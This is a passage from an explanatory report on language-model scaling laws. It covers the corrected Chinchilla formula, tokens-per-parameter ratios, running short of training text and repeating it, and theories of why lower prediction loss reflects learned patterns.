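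The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's lead is about half what it was before. The estimated floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, and the loss above it falls with an exponent of 0.178 instead of about 0.154. These numbers are also uncertain. B is estimated at 2085 with a standard error of about 1,300, and a different value can fit almost as well if b changes with it.

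Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper don't match the model dimensions listed beside them. The count from the standard formula differs from the reported count for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

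They then altered the parameter counts to test how errors would affect the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the ratio but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every count, or subtracting it, makes the ratio change as compute grows. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly the second kind of error, which fits Pearce and Song's finding. The study used the points Besiroglu's team had read off the chart, so it supports the analysis of DeepMind's runs but adds no new runs.

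### How far the ratio of 20 holds

The finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate has held up better than the specific ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute analysis on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and found exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size. The best ratio depends on the type of model and the training data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek found in 2024 that cleaner text favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. For the pulse-based models, Saunders and colleagues measured a best ratio between 3.5 and 5.5.

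Some of the variation in the recommended ratio comes from how researchers run their studies. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that teams fit different equations, train their models differently and use different fitting methods, and that any of these differences can change the ratio.

The best ratio for the largest budgets is less certain. The Chinchilla formula assumes that size and data reduce the loss independently of each other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs and found that it isn't quite true: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They propose

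L = E + (A / N^a + B / D^b)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. For other values of k, it brings back the link between size and data that Kaplan's combined formula had. On one set of runs, this cut the average error in predictions for larger amounts of data from 2.0% to 0.9%. The two formulas can recommend very different models. At the scale of today's largest training runs, their best ratios differ by a factor of 100. Where the researchers could compare the two with measurements, the new formula's ratio followed the trend more closely.

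*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes a simpler approach to some of the same data. It assumes that a and b are both one third, which makes the best ratio of data to model size constant, and then checks this by finding the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. That size grew as C^0.5 both in Chinchilla's runs and in one of the two sets that Meta's researchers had used. Apart from a few runs held back for testing, the largest runs in these datasets used about 10²² FLOP or less, so applying either study to models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP means extrapolating a long way.

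### Why developers train past the optimum

Few developers now follow the ratio of 20, whatever its exact value. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the published figures for 257 base models:

| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

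(The first three rows cover dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.)

Chinchilla's ratio was meant to minimize loss for a fixed training budget, but most developers also care how much compute the model takes to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives this as the reason companies train small models on so much text. One of its examples is Google's Gemma 7B, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. A model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token to train and about 2N per token to produce an answer, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it.

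Under the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, 35 billion, would reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It would then use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations for each token it processed, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model can therefore save compute overall in a popular chatbot, which can process that many tokens, but not in a single experiment.

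More text can only partly make up for a smaller model. It doesn't shrink the size term, which for a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters is larger than Chinchilla's entire loss above the floor. By the formula, no amount of text would let such a model match Chinchilla's loss, at least with the methods and text of 2022.

Sampling several answers to each question strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that when a developer plans for repeated sampling from the start, the best use of the total compute for training and answering is to train a smaller model for longer. Longer training also needs more text, and developers who run out have to repeat some of it.

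The ratio of tokens to parameters is unclear for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 for each of its 49 billion active parameters but about 21 for each of its 1.6 trillion total parameters. The second figure is close to Chinchilla's rule of about 20, but that rule came from dense models, where the two counts are the same, so it doesn't show which count to use.

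### The same compute with different results

All this means that an amount of training compute does not determine the loss. The corrected formula gives these losses for four ways of spending Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 2.03 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 1.99 |
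| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.2 | 2.03 |

Missing the best model size by a factor of two raises the loss very little. Larger misses waste more compute than the losses suggest. With the best split, a developer could reach a loss of 2.03 with only about a sixth of this compute. The first and last rows are rough, because Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula can be wrong by several percent when model size and data are far out of balance, which is as large as the differences in the table.

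The compute law in the previous section applies to runs that use the best split between model size and data at every budget. Added compute lowers loss less when developers choose a different split for other reasons, such as to get a model that costs less to run. Suppose a developer has trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount, and then gets 100 times as much compute. The best split lowers the predicted loss from 2.17 to 1.97. Training a model of the same size on more text lowers it only to 2.03. The developer gives up almost a third of the improvement, but the model costs a tenth as much to run as the one from the best split.

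## What happens when new training text runs short

A developer with more compute but no new text can train a larger model on the same text, or train for longer by repeating it. Either choice lowers the loss, but only up to a point.

### A larger model on the same text

In the Chinchilla loss formula, a larger model shrinks only the size term. The data term stays as it was and in effect becomes part of the floor. Chinchilla itself is a convenient example. By the corrected formula, its loss consists of a floor of 1.817, a size term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.075. If the developer gets more compute, the predictions are:

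| Training compute | Loss, same 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, best split with new text | Text needed for the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 10 times | 1.93 | 1.92 | 4.3 trillion |
| 100 times | 1.91 | 1.89 | 13 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 1.90 | 1.86 | 41 trillion |
| Unlimited | 1.89 | 1.82 | Unlimited |

A shortage of text makes very little difference at first. With ten times the compute, a model trained on the old text has a loss only about 0.01 higher than one trained with enough new text. But even an infinitely large model trained on the old text could not get below a loss of 1.89, which a developer with enough new text could reach with about 60 times the original compute. That factor is about the same for any starting amount of text, because when compute is split optimally between model size and text, the data term always makes up about half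 of the loss above the floor. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, did a similar calculation for 300 trillion tokens and put the possible gain at up to 100 times.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured such a limit on a small scale. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they liked. For models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with training settings tuned for each size, the loss followed

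L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions. Going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss from 3.60 to 3.47. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.03. These models had already gone through the text 8 or 16 times, so the limit of 3.43 includes the benefit of repetition.

### Repeating the text

Until 2023, most large language models trained on each piece of text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any text. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes experiments by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating a small part of the text could make larger models worse.

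Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole dataset instead. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes (called epochs) over the text. In one set of runs, they fixed the text and varied the model size and number of passes. In another, they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was new.

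They summarized the results with the idea of effective tokens, the amount of new text that would have been as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15. Each further pass is then worth slightly less than the one before:

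| Passes over the text | Effective tokens, as a multiple of the distinct tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion tokens once. Useful gains continued to about 16 passes and then shrank quickly.

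In the Chinchilla example, four passes through the data would make 1.4 trillion tokens count as 5.2 trillion. Unlimited passes would make them count as 22 trillion and reduce the minimum loss for an infinitely large model from 1.89 to 1.84. This calculation combines two separately fitted formulas and assumes that repetition never does harm.

### When repetition does harm

A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorize the text and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including ones with 44 passes over the same text, but their formula can't represent it. Kim and colleagues point out that the formula was fitted without most of the runs that overfitted. In their own experiments with ordinary settings, too many passes raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600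 million.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest form is

P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but every repeat also adds to the penalty, and it adds more when the model is large or the text is scarce. Eventually the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks. They fitted this to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes.

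Their advice is the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues recommended, which was to put most extra compute into more passes. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some budget it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. They trace the disagreement to the constants in the earlier study's base formula, which came from DeepMind's training runs and fitted the study's own runs poorly. With constants from the right runs, most of the evidence that extra parameters quickly lose their value disappeared. They also trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

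| Source of the advice | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Much of the harm comes from settings that developers chose when text was plentiful. The most important is weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero and makes memorizing harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%, although it slightly raised the loss when no text was repeated. Kim and colleagues needed about 30 times the usual strength for their largest models, and with that change, larger models kept improving.

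Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, rebuilt the formula to separate distinct tokens, D, from all tokens processed, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), where h = A / N^a + B / T^b + G × N^g / D^d

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two parts of h correspond to the size and data terms, and the third represents overfitting. Because the third part grows with model size, each amount of text has a best model size, and models larger than that do worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu fitted the formula to nine sets of training runs, five of them from published language-model studies, and tested it on larger runs or larger datasets that they had held back. It was more accurate than five competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests.

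Bryant and Liu's overfitting term doesn't depend on the number of passes, whereas the penalty in Lovelace's formula does. One reason is that Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss at any point in a run, while Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end. A developer who watches the loss can stop training before repetition raises it, so too many passes mainly waste compute. Whether a larger model does worse on the same text seems to depend on the training settings, since Kim's tuned models didn't do worse as they grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

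### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public text from web statistics. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, which average 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token is about 4 bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10% to 40% of it good enough for training, then adjusted upward because developers can train on the same text more than once. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure already includes repetition, applying the effective-token formula to it would count the benefit twice.

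The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4 times a year. Combining that trend with a forecast based on compute, the team expected a single training run to use the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the developer followed the Chinchilla ratio. Training smaller models on more text would move the date up to 2027 if done moderately and to 2025 if taken to an extreme.

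More recent compute figures also give a date of about 2028. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that training compute grows about 5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase over Grok 4 takes just under three years. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, about a ninth of the effective stock.

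Earlier forecasts predicted a shortage too soon. In 2022 the same team predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, based on a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. The team changed its forecast after two findings. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger, and the work on repetition multiplied it by another two to five. The older view was still circulating in April 2024, when Semafor reported that Stanford's AI Index was warning of a shortage within months, while Epoch AI's director already believed there was enough text for five or six more years. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, according to The Living Library, cites projections of a shortage between 2026 and 2032.

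Outsiders can't easily tell whether the shortage has begun, because the largest developers disclose little about their data. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4's dataset, and Google did not publish Gemini Ultra's. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens for each by assuming the Chinchilla ratio, which few developers now follow. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, so any shortage isn't visibly holding it back, but the published curve doesn't show how much of the text was new, repeated or artificial.

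### Ways round the limit

Synthetic data, text that AI models write for training, is the only substitute with no obvious limit on quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The quality of synthetic data is harder to establish. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models lost the variety of human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* adds that a model can only write what fits the patterns it has already learned, and those patterns may not include the abilities developers want next.

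Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. Checking adds information the model didn't have by separating its correct attempts from its mistakes. The evidence is weaker for general text, and The Living Library reports that, according to the 2026 AI Index, synthetic data is not a full substitute in pretraining. In one favorable result, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly beat the first and about matched the 3.43 limit for a single infinitely large model. The researchers think this works somewhat like averaging two models.

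Other media would add less than their volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Even if each of these tokens were as useful as a text token, the total would be about four times the raw text on the indexed web, which would delay the shortage by less than two years at 2.4-fold growth a year. There is some evidence that training on several media together helps with each of them, but not that video can replace text one for one. Using private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would seriously harm privacy. Computer code is a more modest addition. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the effective tokens, even on tasks involving only ordinary language.

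More data-efficient training is the best-measured option, but only in small models. Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. They estimate that with unlimited compute this would match the ordinary method using 5.17 times less text. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less. The ordinary method already repeated its text, so these gains are in addition to any from repetition. A fivefold reduction would postpone the shortage by almost two years at the historical growth rate. However, the largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, about 20,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's run.

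They also applied their methods to an existing model with 3 billion parameters while training it further on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, an ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. The comparison gives the ensemble an advantage, because the single model kept its original settings. Processing fewer tokens before each adjustment to the model had alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

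A different training task may help too. Diffusion language models learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that they overfit much less on repeated text than ordinary models do, and looks for parts of the method that could be used to train ordinary models.

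Synthetic data and ensembles use extra compute to make up for missing text. A developer with more chips can therefore delay the data limit, but part of the added compute goes into generating text or training several models. The Chinchilla formula doesn't predict how much that part will help. Epoch AI, in its work for Google DeepMind, judged that developers can probably overcome the data limit through 2030.

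## Whether lower prediction error means more learned patterns

The argument's third claim is that a model with lower loss has learned more of the patterns in the text. In a weak sense this has to be true, since a model can only lower its loss on unseen text by using some regularity that text shares with its training text. But the loss is a single average, so it doesn't show what kind of regularity the model found.

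### What "more patterns" could mean

A better model could differ from a worse one in at least four ways:

- It has learned more separate regularities, such as the endings of more idioms or the capitals of more countries.
- It represents the same regularities more precisely. Both models expect "night" after "Rain fell all", but the better one gives it a more accurate probability.
- It has memorized more passages word for word, such as song lyrics and software licenses that also turn up in new text.
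- It has replaced many special cases with one general rule.

A model that learns a general rule can end up with fewer patterns than before. For example, there are 81 million addition problems with two four-digit numbers. A model could store the answers one by one, or it could learn to add, which would lower the loss and make the stored answers unnecessary.

Memorized passages can explain only part of a low loss. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about 5,600 gigabytes of text. If the corrected estimate of the loss floor is right, even perfect compression would leave about 460 gigabytes. Chinchilla's parameters could then hold less than a third of the training text, even if they stored nothing else. New text also rarely repeats old text for long. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences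 of five tokens, so a model regularly has to predict what follows a passage it has never seen.

### Common patterns first, rare ones later

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory closest to the everyday phrase "learning more patterns". In this theory, knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. Each is a fact or skill that a model either has or doesn't. A well-trained model first learns the pieces that help with prediction most often, and scaling up lets it learn pieces that help less often.

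The power law then follows from one more assumption, about how often each pattern is useful. Suppose the k-th most common pattern helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(a+1), and that learning any pattern lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it applies. A model that has learned the first n patterns still has extra loss on every token that needs a later one. The total share of those tokens is proportional to

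(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a

so the loss above the floor falls as n^−a. The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the frequencies.

With a = 0.076, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, the formula gives:

| Patterns learned | Share of the loss above the floor that remains | New patterns since the row above | Average share removed by each new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
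| 1,000 | 57% | | |
| 10,000 | 48% | 9,000 | 1/99,000 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 90,000 | 1/1,200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 34% | 900,000 | 1/14,000,000 |

Learning ten times as many patterns lowers the remaining loss by only 16%, because each new pattern is rarer. Each step in the table adds ten times as many new patterns as the step before, but each is useful only about a twelfth as often.

Real text contains many rare patterns. In a collection of educational web pages, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* counted about 130 million different pairs of neighboring tokens, about three-quarters of which appeared five times or fewer.

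The 16% figure depends heavily on the exponent. That exponent, 0.076, came from a fit with no floor, but the quantization formula describes only the loss above a floor. With the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula, 0.348, ten times as many patterns would remove 55% of that loss, so returns would still diminish, but far less severely.

Michaud and colleagues relate patterns to model size by assuming that every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of patterns grows in proportion to N and the loss above the floor falls as N^−a. For data, they assume that a model has to see a pattern some minimum number of times to learn it. The n-th pattern appears about D × n^−(a+1) times in D tokens, so the number of patterns learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

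This theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size, but the fits in earlier sections show the opposite. Based on the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for size, the exponent for data should be 0.071, but they measured 0.095. For the corrected Chinchilla formula, it should be 0.26, but the measured value is 0.366. One likely reason is that the theory treats a larger model as only having more room for patterns, a simplification that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, larger models also learn more from the same amount of text.

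### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task in which their assumptions were true by design. A small network received a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Each of the task's 500 subtasks used a different set of three bits, and extra input bits identified the subtask. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, with the frequency of the kth most common subtask proportional to k^−1.4.

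Larger networks and those trained for longer solved more of the subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law. This shows that many sudden drops can combine into a smooth curve, but not that language has the same structure.

For language, the team used the Pythia models, a family of openly available models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million tokens. The average fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six models. (The seventh and largest didn't fit the trend, and they left it out.)

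The losses on individual tokens gave the theory less support. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as it had in the toy task, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many patterns at once, but a smooth process with no separate pieces would produce much the same result. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything is learned in separate pieces probably their riskiest. They trained only one model at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel.

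In the most direct test, Michaud and colleagues tried to identify the individual skills a model had learned. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated how changing each parameter would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar results, reasoning that two predictions that depend on the same parameters probably use the same skill. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the correct tokens were different numbers, but each continued a numbered sequence.

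If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. The exponent of 0.083 implies that group size falls with rank as k^−1.08, and the team measured k^−1.24. They put the uncertainty of the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the prediction, but also with a wide range of other values. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted the Pythia losses with a floor below which loss cannot fall, which nearly doubled the 0.083 exponent. That would change the prediction to about k^−1.16, which is closer to the measurement, but the measurement is too uncertain for the closer match to strengthen the evidence.

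### Finer detail instead of more patterns

Other theories predict the same falling curve even if the model learns no new patterns. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that learning curves can look alike whether the cause is too little data, too restricted a model or unfinished training. We therefore can't tell from the curve alone which theory is right.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric explanation of why larger networks predict better. (Kaplan also led the 2020 scaling study.) A trained network turns each passage into a list of numbers, a point in a space, and passages that call for similar predictions are close together. Suppose these points vary in d independent directions. The network divides the space into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each one. With more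 parameters, it can use smaller regions and so predict more precisely.

The exponent follows from counting regions. If each region has sides of length s, filling the space takes about s^−d of them, and the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With a straight-line approximation inside each region, the error is proportional to s², and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, or s⁴. Therefore

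loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent is smaller when there are more directions, because halving the sides of the regions in d directions takes 2^d times as many parameters. This explains why the gains from scale can come so slowly and continue for so long.

The formula worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to copy other networks with a known number of inputs, but less well for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while they measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model. This is consistent with their expectation that the exponent would be at least 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, but it means the formula is only a loose bound for language. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 widens the gap because it implies only about 11 dimensions.

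Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the geometric theory to the amount of data, since more examples also fill the space more densely. They also described a second situation, in which either the amount of data (D) or the model size stays fixed while the other grows very large. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/D or 1/width, regardless of the data, because only random variation is left to average out. In experiments on images, merging the categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed them considerably. This fits the idea that the shape of the input data matters, although the link between exponent and dimension was less clear for real images than for artificial tasks.

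A more recent theory starts from how models store information. A language model represents each token as a list of at most a few thousand numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width, m. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Models use these extra directions to store far more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. As a result, the features overlap and interfere with each other.

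*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a toy model that had to compress thousands of features into a narrow layer and then recover them, with control over how strongly the features overlapped. With little overlap, the model kept only the most common features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. As in the quantization model, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, the model kept all the features, and its loss came from interference between them. This loss fell as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions in the layer, for a wide range of feature frequencies, because when many directions share an m-dimensional space, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m.

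Liu and colleagues then checked four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The directions for different tokens in the output layer overlapped by roughly the predicted amount. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with width m as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted m^−1. In Chinchilla's models, the number of parameters grew as about m^2.5, so doubling the width, which roughly halves this part of the loss, took nearly six times as many parameters.

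On this account, a larger model has mostly the same features as a smaller one but separates them more clearly. The evidence for this account is better than the evidence for the quantization model in one respect, because it includes a measurement inside large models that matches the theory. But the comparison between measurement and theory treats each vocabulary token as one feature. Facts and skills are harder to locate, and larger models could still have more of them.

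*Neural Scaling Universality* combines this with two other sources of loss, unfinished training and limited depth (the number of layers in a model). It argues that most layers do similar work, so adding layers averages out errors instead of building up more complex ideas. When a developer splits compute optimally, the paper's formula attributes half of the loss above the floor to unfinished training, a third to limited width and a sixth to limited depth. All three can add to the loss without the model missing any particular pattern.

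### Scaling laws without a power law in the data

The quantization model requires pattern frequencies to follow a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tested whether a power law in the loss depends on one in the data. The researchers trained small Transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections. Each step of a walk was equally likely to follow any connection from the current point. Predicting the next point amounts to learning which points are connected, and neither the points nor the connections have frequencies that follow a power law.

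The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The researchers also fitted exponentials to check whether another type of falling curve would fit as well, but their average squared errors were about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data.

This counts against the quantization model as a general explanation of scaling laws, because the data here had no long tail of increasingly rare patterns. The researchers think the geometric theory doesn't apply either, because a sequence of separate points has no obvious smooth space for a model to divide. The superposition theory doesn't need a power law in the data, so it could still apply, but nobody has shown that it explains these results. The researchers also suggest that a power law could develop inside the model during training even if the data has none.

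The structure of language could still partly determine the exponents. The same study trained two-layer models on increasingly realistic texts. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of token pairs, to about 0.5 on real text. It shouldn't change this much if exponents are the same regardless of the data, as *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes. However, that paper allows exponents to depend on the data early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

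*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the structure of language matters. In its theory, more text lets a model use words from further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and a model can learn the link only if it is stronger than the chance variation in the training text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the link weakens as n^−0.88 for tokens n places apart. Chance variation falls as D^−0.5, where D is the amount of training text. The two are equal at a distance that grows as D^0.57, so ten times as much text lets the model use words about 3.7 times as far back.

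They also measured how much earlier tokens help predict the next one. When a model can use the last n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token, above its floor, falls as n^−0.325. Combining the two measurements gives a loss that falls as D^−0.185, or D^−0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions matched the models the team trained, even though the theory has no constants that can be fitted to the loss curves. Here lower loss does mean that a model has learned more patterns, specifically links between tokens farther apart. But the experiments only reached distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models can use passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

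### What models learn, and in what order

If larger models learn what smaller ones learn and then more, their predictions of individual tokens should show it. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) checked this in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models were all trained on the same text, and the researchers had copies of them saved at many points during training.

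Researchers looked for tokens on which a model had stopped improving after the first tenth of its training. The larger models had also finished learning the tokens that a model with 1.3 billion parameters had learned by then. The largest model had finished others that the smaller ones were still learning. Most of the tokens learned this early were punctuation and words such as "of" and "the". Models of different sizes also made similar predictions when their overall loss was the same, despite having used different amounts of compute to reach it.

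This supports the idea that models learn patterns in a common order, and it means that within one family of models, loss is a good guide to what a model has learned. It doesn't show that the order depends on frequency alone, or that the same holds for models trained on different text.

Models also got worse at predicting some tokens during training. On these tokens, the smaller models got steadily worse after the early part of training, while the larger models got worse at first and then improved. Xia and colleagues interpret this as overfitting followed by better generalization. If they are right, larger models don't only add new patterns to old ones, but sometimes replace a pattern that led to bad predictions with one that works more widely.

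The team found a similar reversal in whole passages. They generated text by favoring words that were likely according to a 125-million-parameter model but not a 30-billion-parameter one. The text was grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great." Early in training, models of every size assigned such text a rising probability. The smallest never got past this stage, while the larger ones later assigned it a lower probability again. The small models had therefore learned to write fluently, and much of what the larger ones learned beyond that was which text makes sense.

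### Prediction as compression

Many supporters of scaling make the stronger claim that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. They often start from the fact that prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a method called arithmetic coding can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. The average number of bits per token is the loss in different units. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to 2.9 bits per token, compared with about 32 bits for the same token as ordinary text. A lower loss means the model could compress the text further.

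According to this argument, a model eventually has to capture the processes that produced the text in order to keep compressing it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a conversation between two physicists, where predicting the next word can require knowing a lot of physics. Similarly, a model can't reliably continue "2534 + 7261 =" without being able to add.

The argument is strongest for tasks like addition, where there are too many examples to store but a short rule covers them all. It is weaker where a superficial clue accounts for most of the reduction in error. Lower error implies only that the model has found some regularity that helps compress the text, which could equally be a general principle or a common phrase.

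Average loss also gives very little weight to rare skills. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model that can't add has to guess among 10,000 equally likely answers. Learning to add would reduce the loss on that token by 9.2, but the average over all text would fall by less than 0.00001, which is too little for a developer to notice on the loss curve.

Critics object that lower loss shows only that a model is better at imitating text. People write false things as well as true ones, so a perfect predictor would have to predict mistakes as often as people make them. Some of Xia and colleagues' results support this objection. When they replaced words in human text with random ones, larger models still predicted the result better than smaller models, even when every word was random, probably because larger models are better at picking up whatever regularities the preceding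 text has. Larger models also gave higher probabilities to the wrong answers in 74 sets of multiple-choice questions.

The models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers as training went on, but the gap between the two grew. Imitation can't fully explain that gap unless it includes some knowledge of which answers are right. A model needs to know some physics to imitate a physicist well, but it will imitate a confused student just as readily if that fits the text.

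## From lower prediction error to skill at tasks

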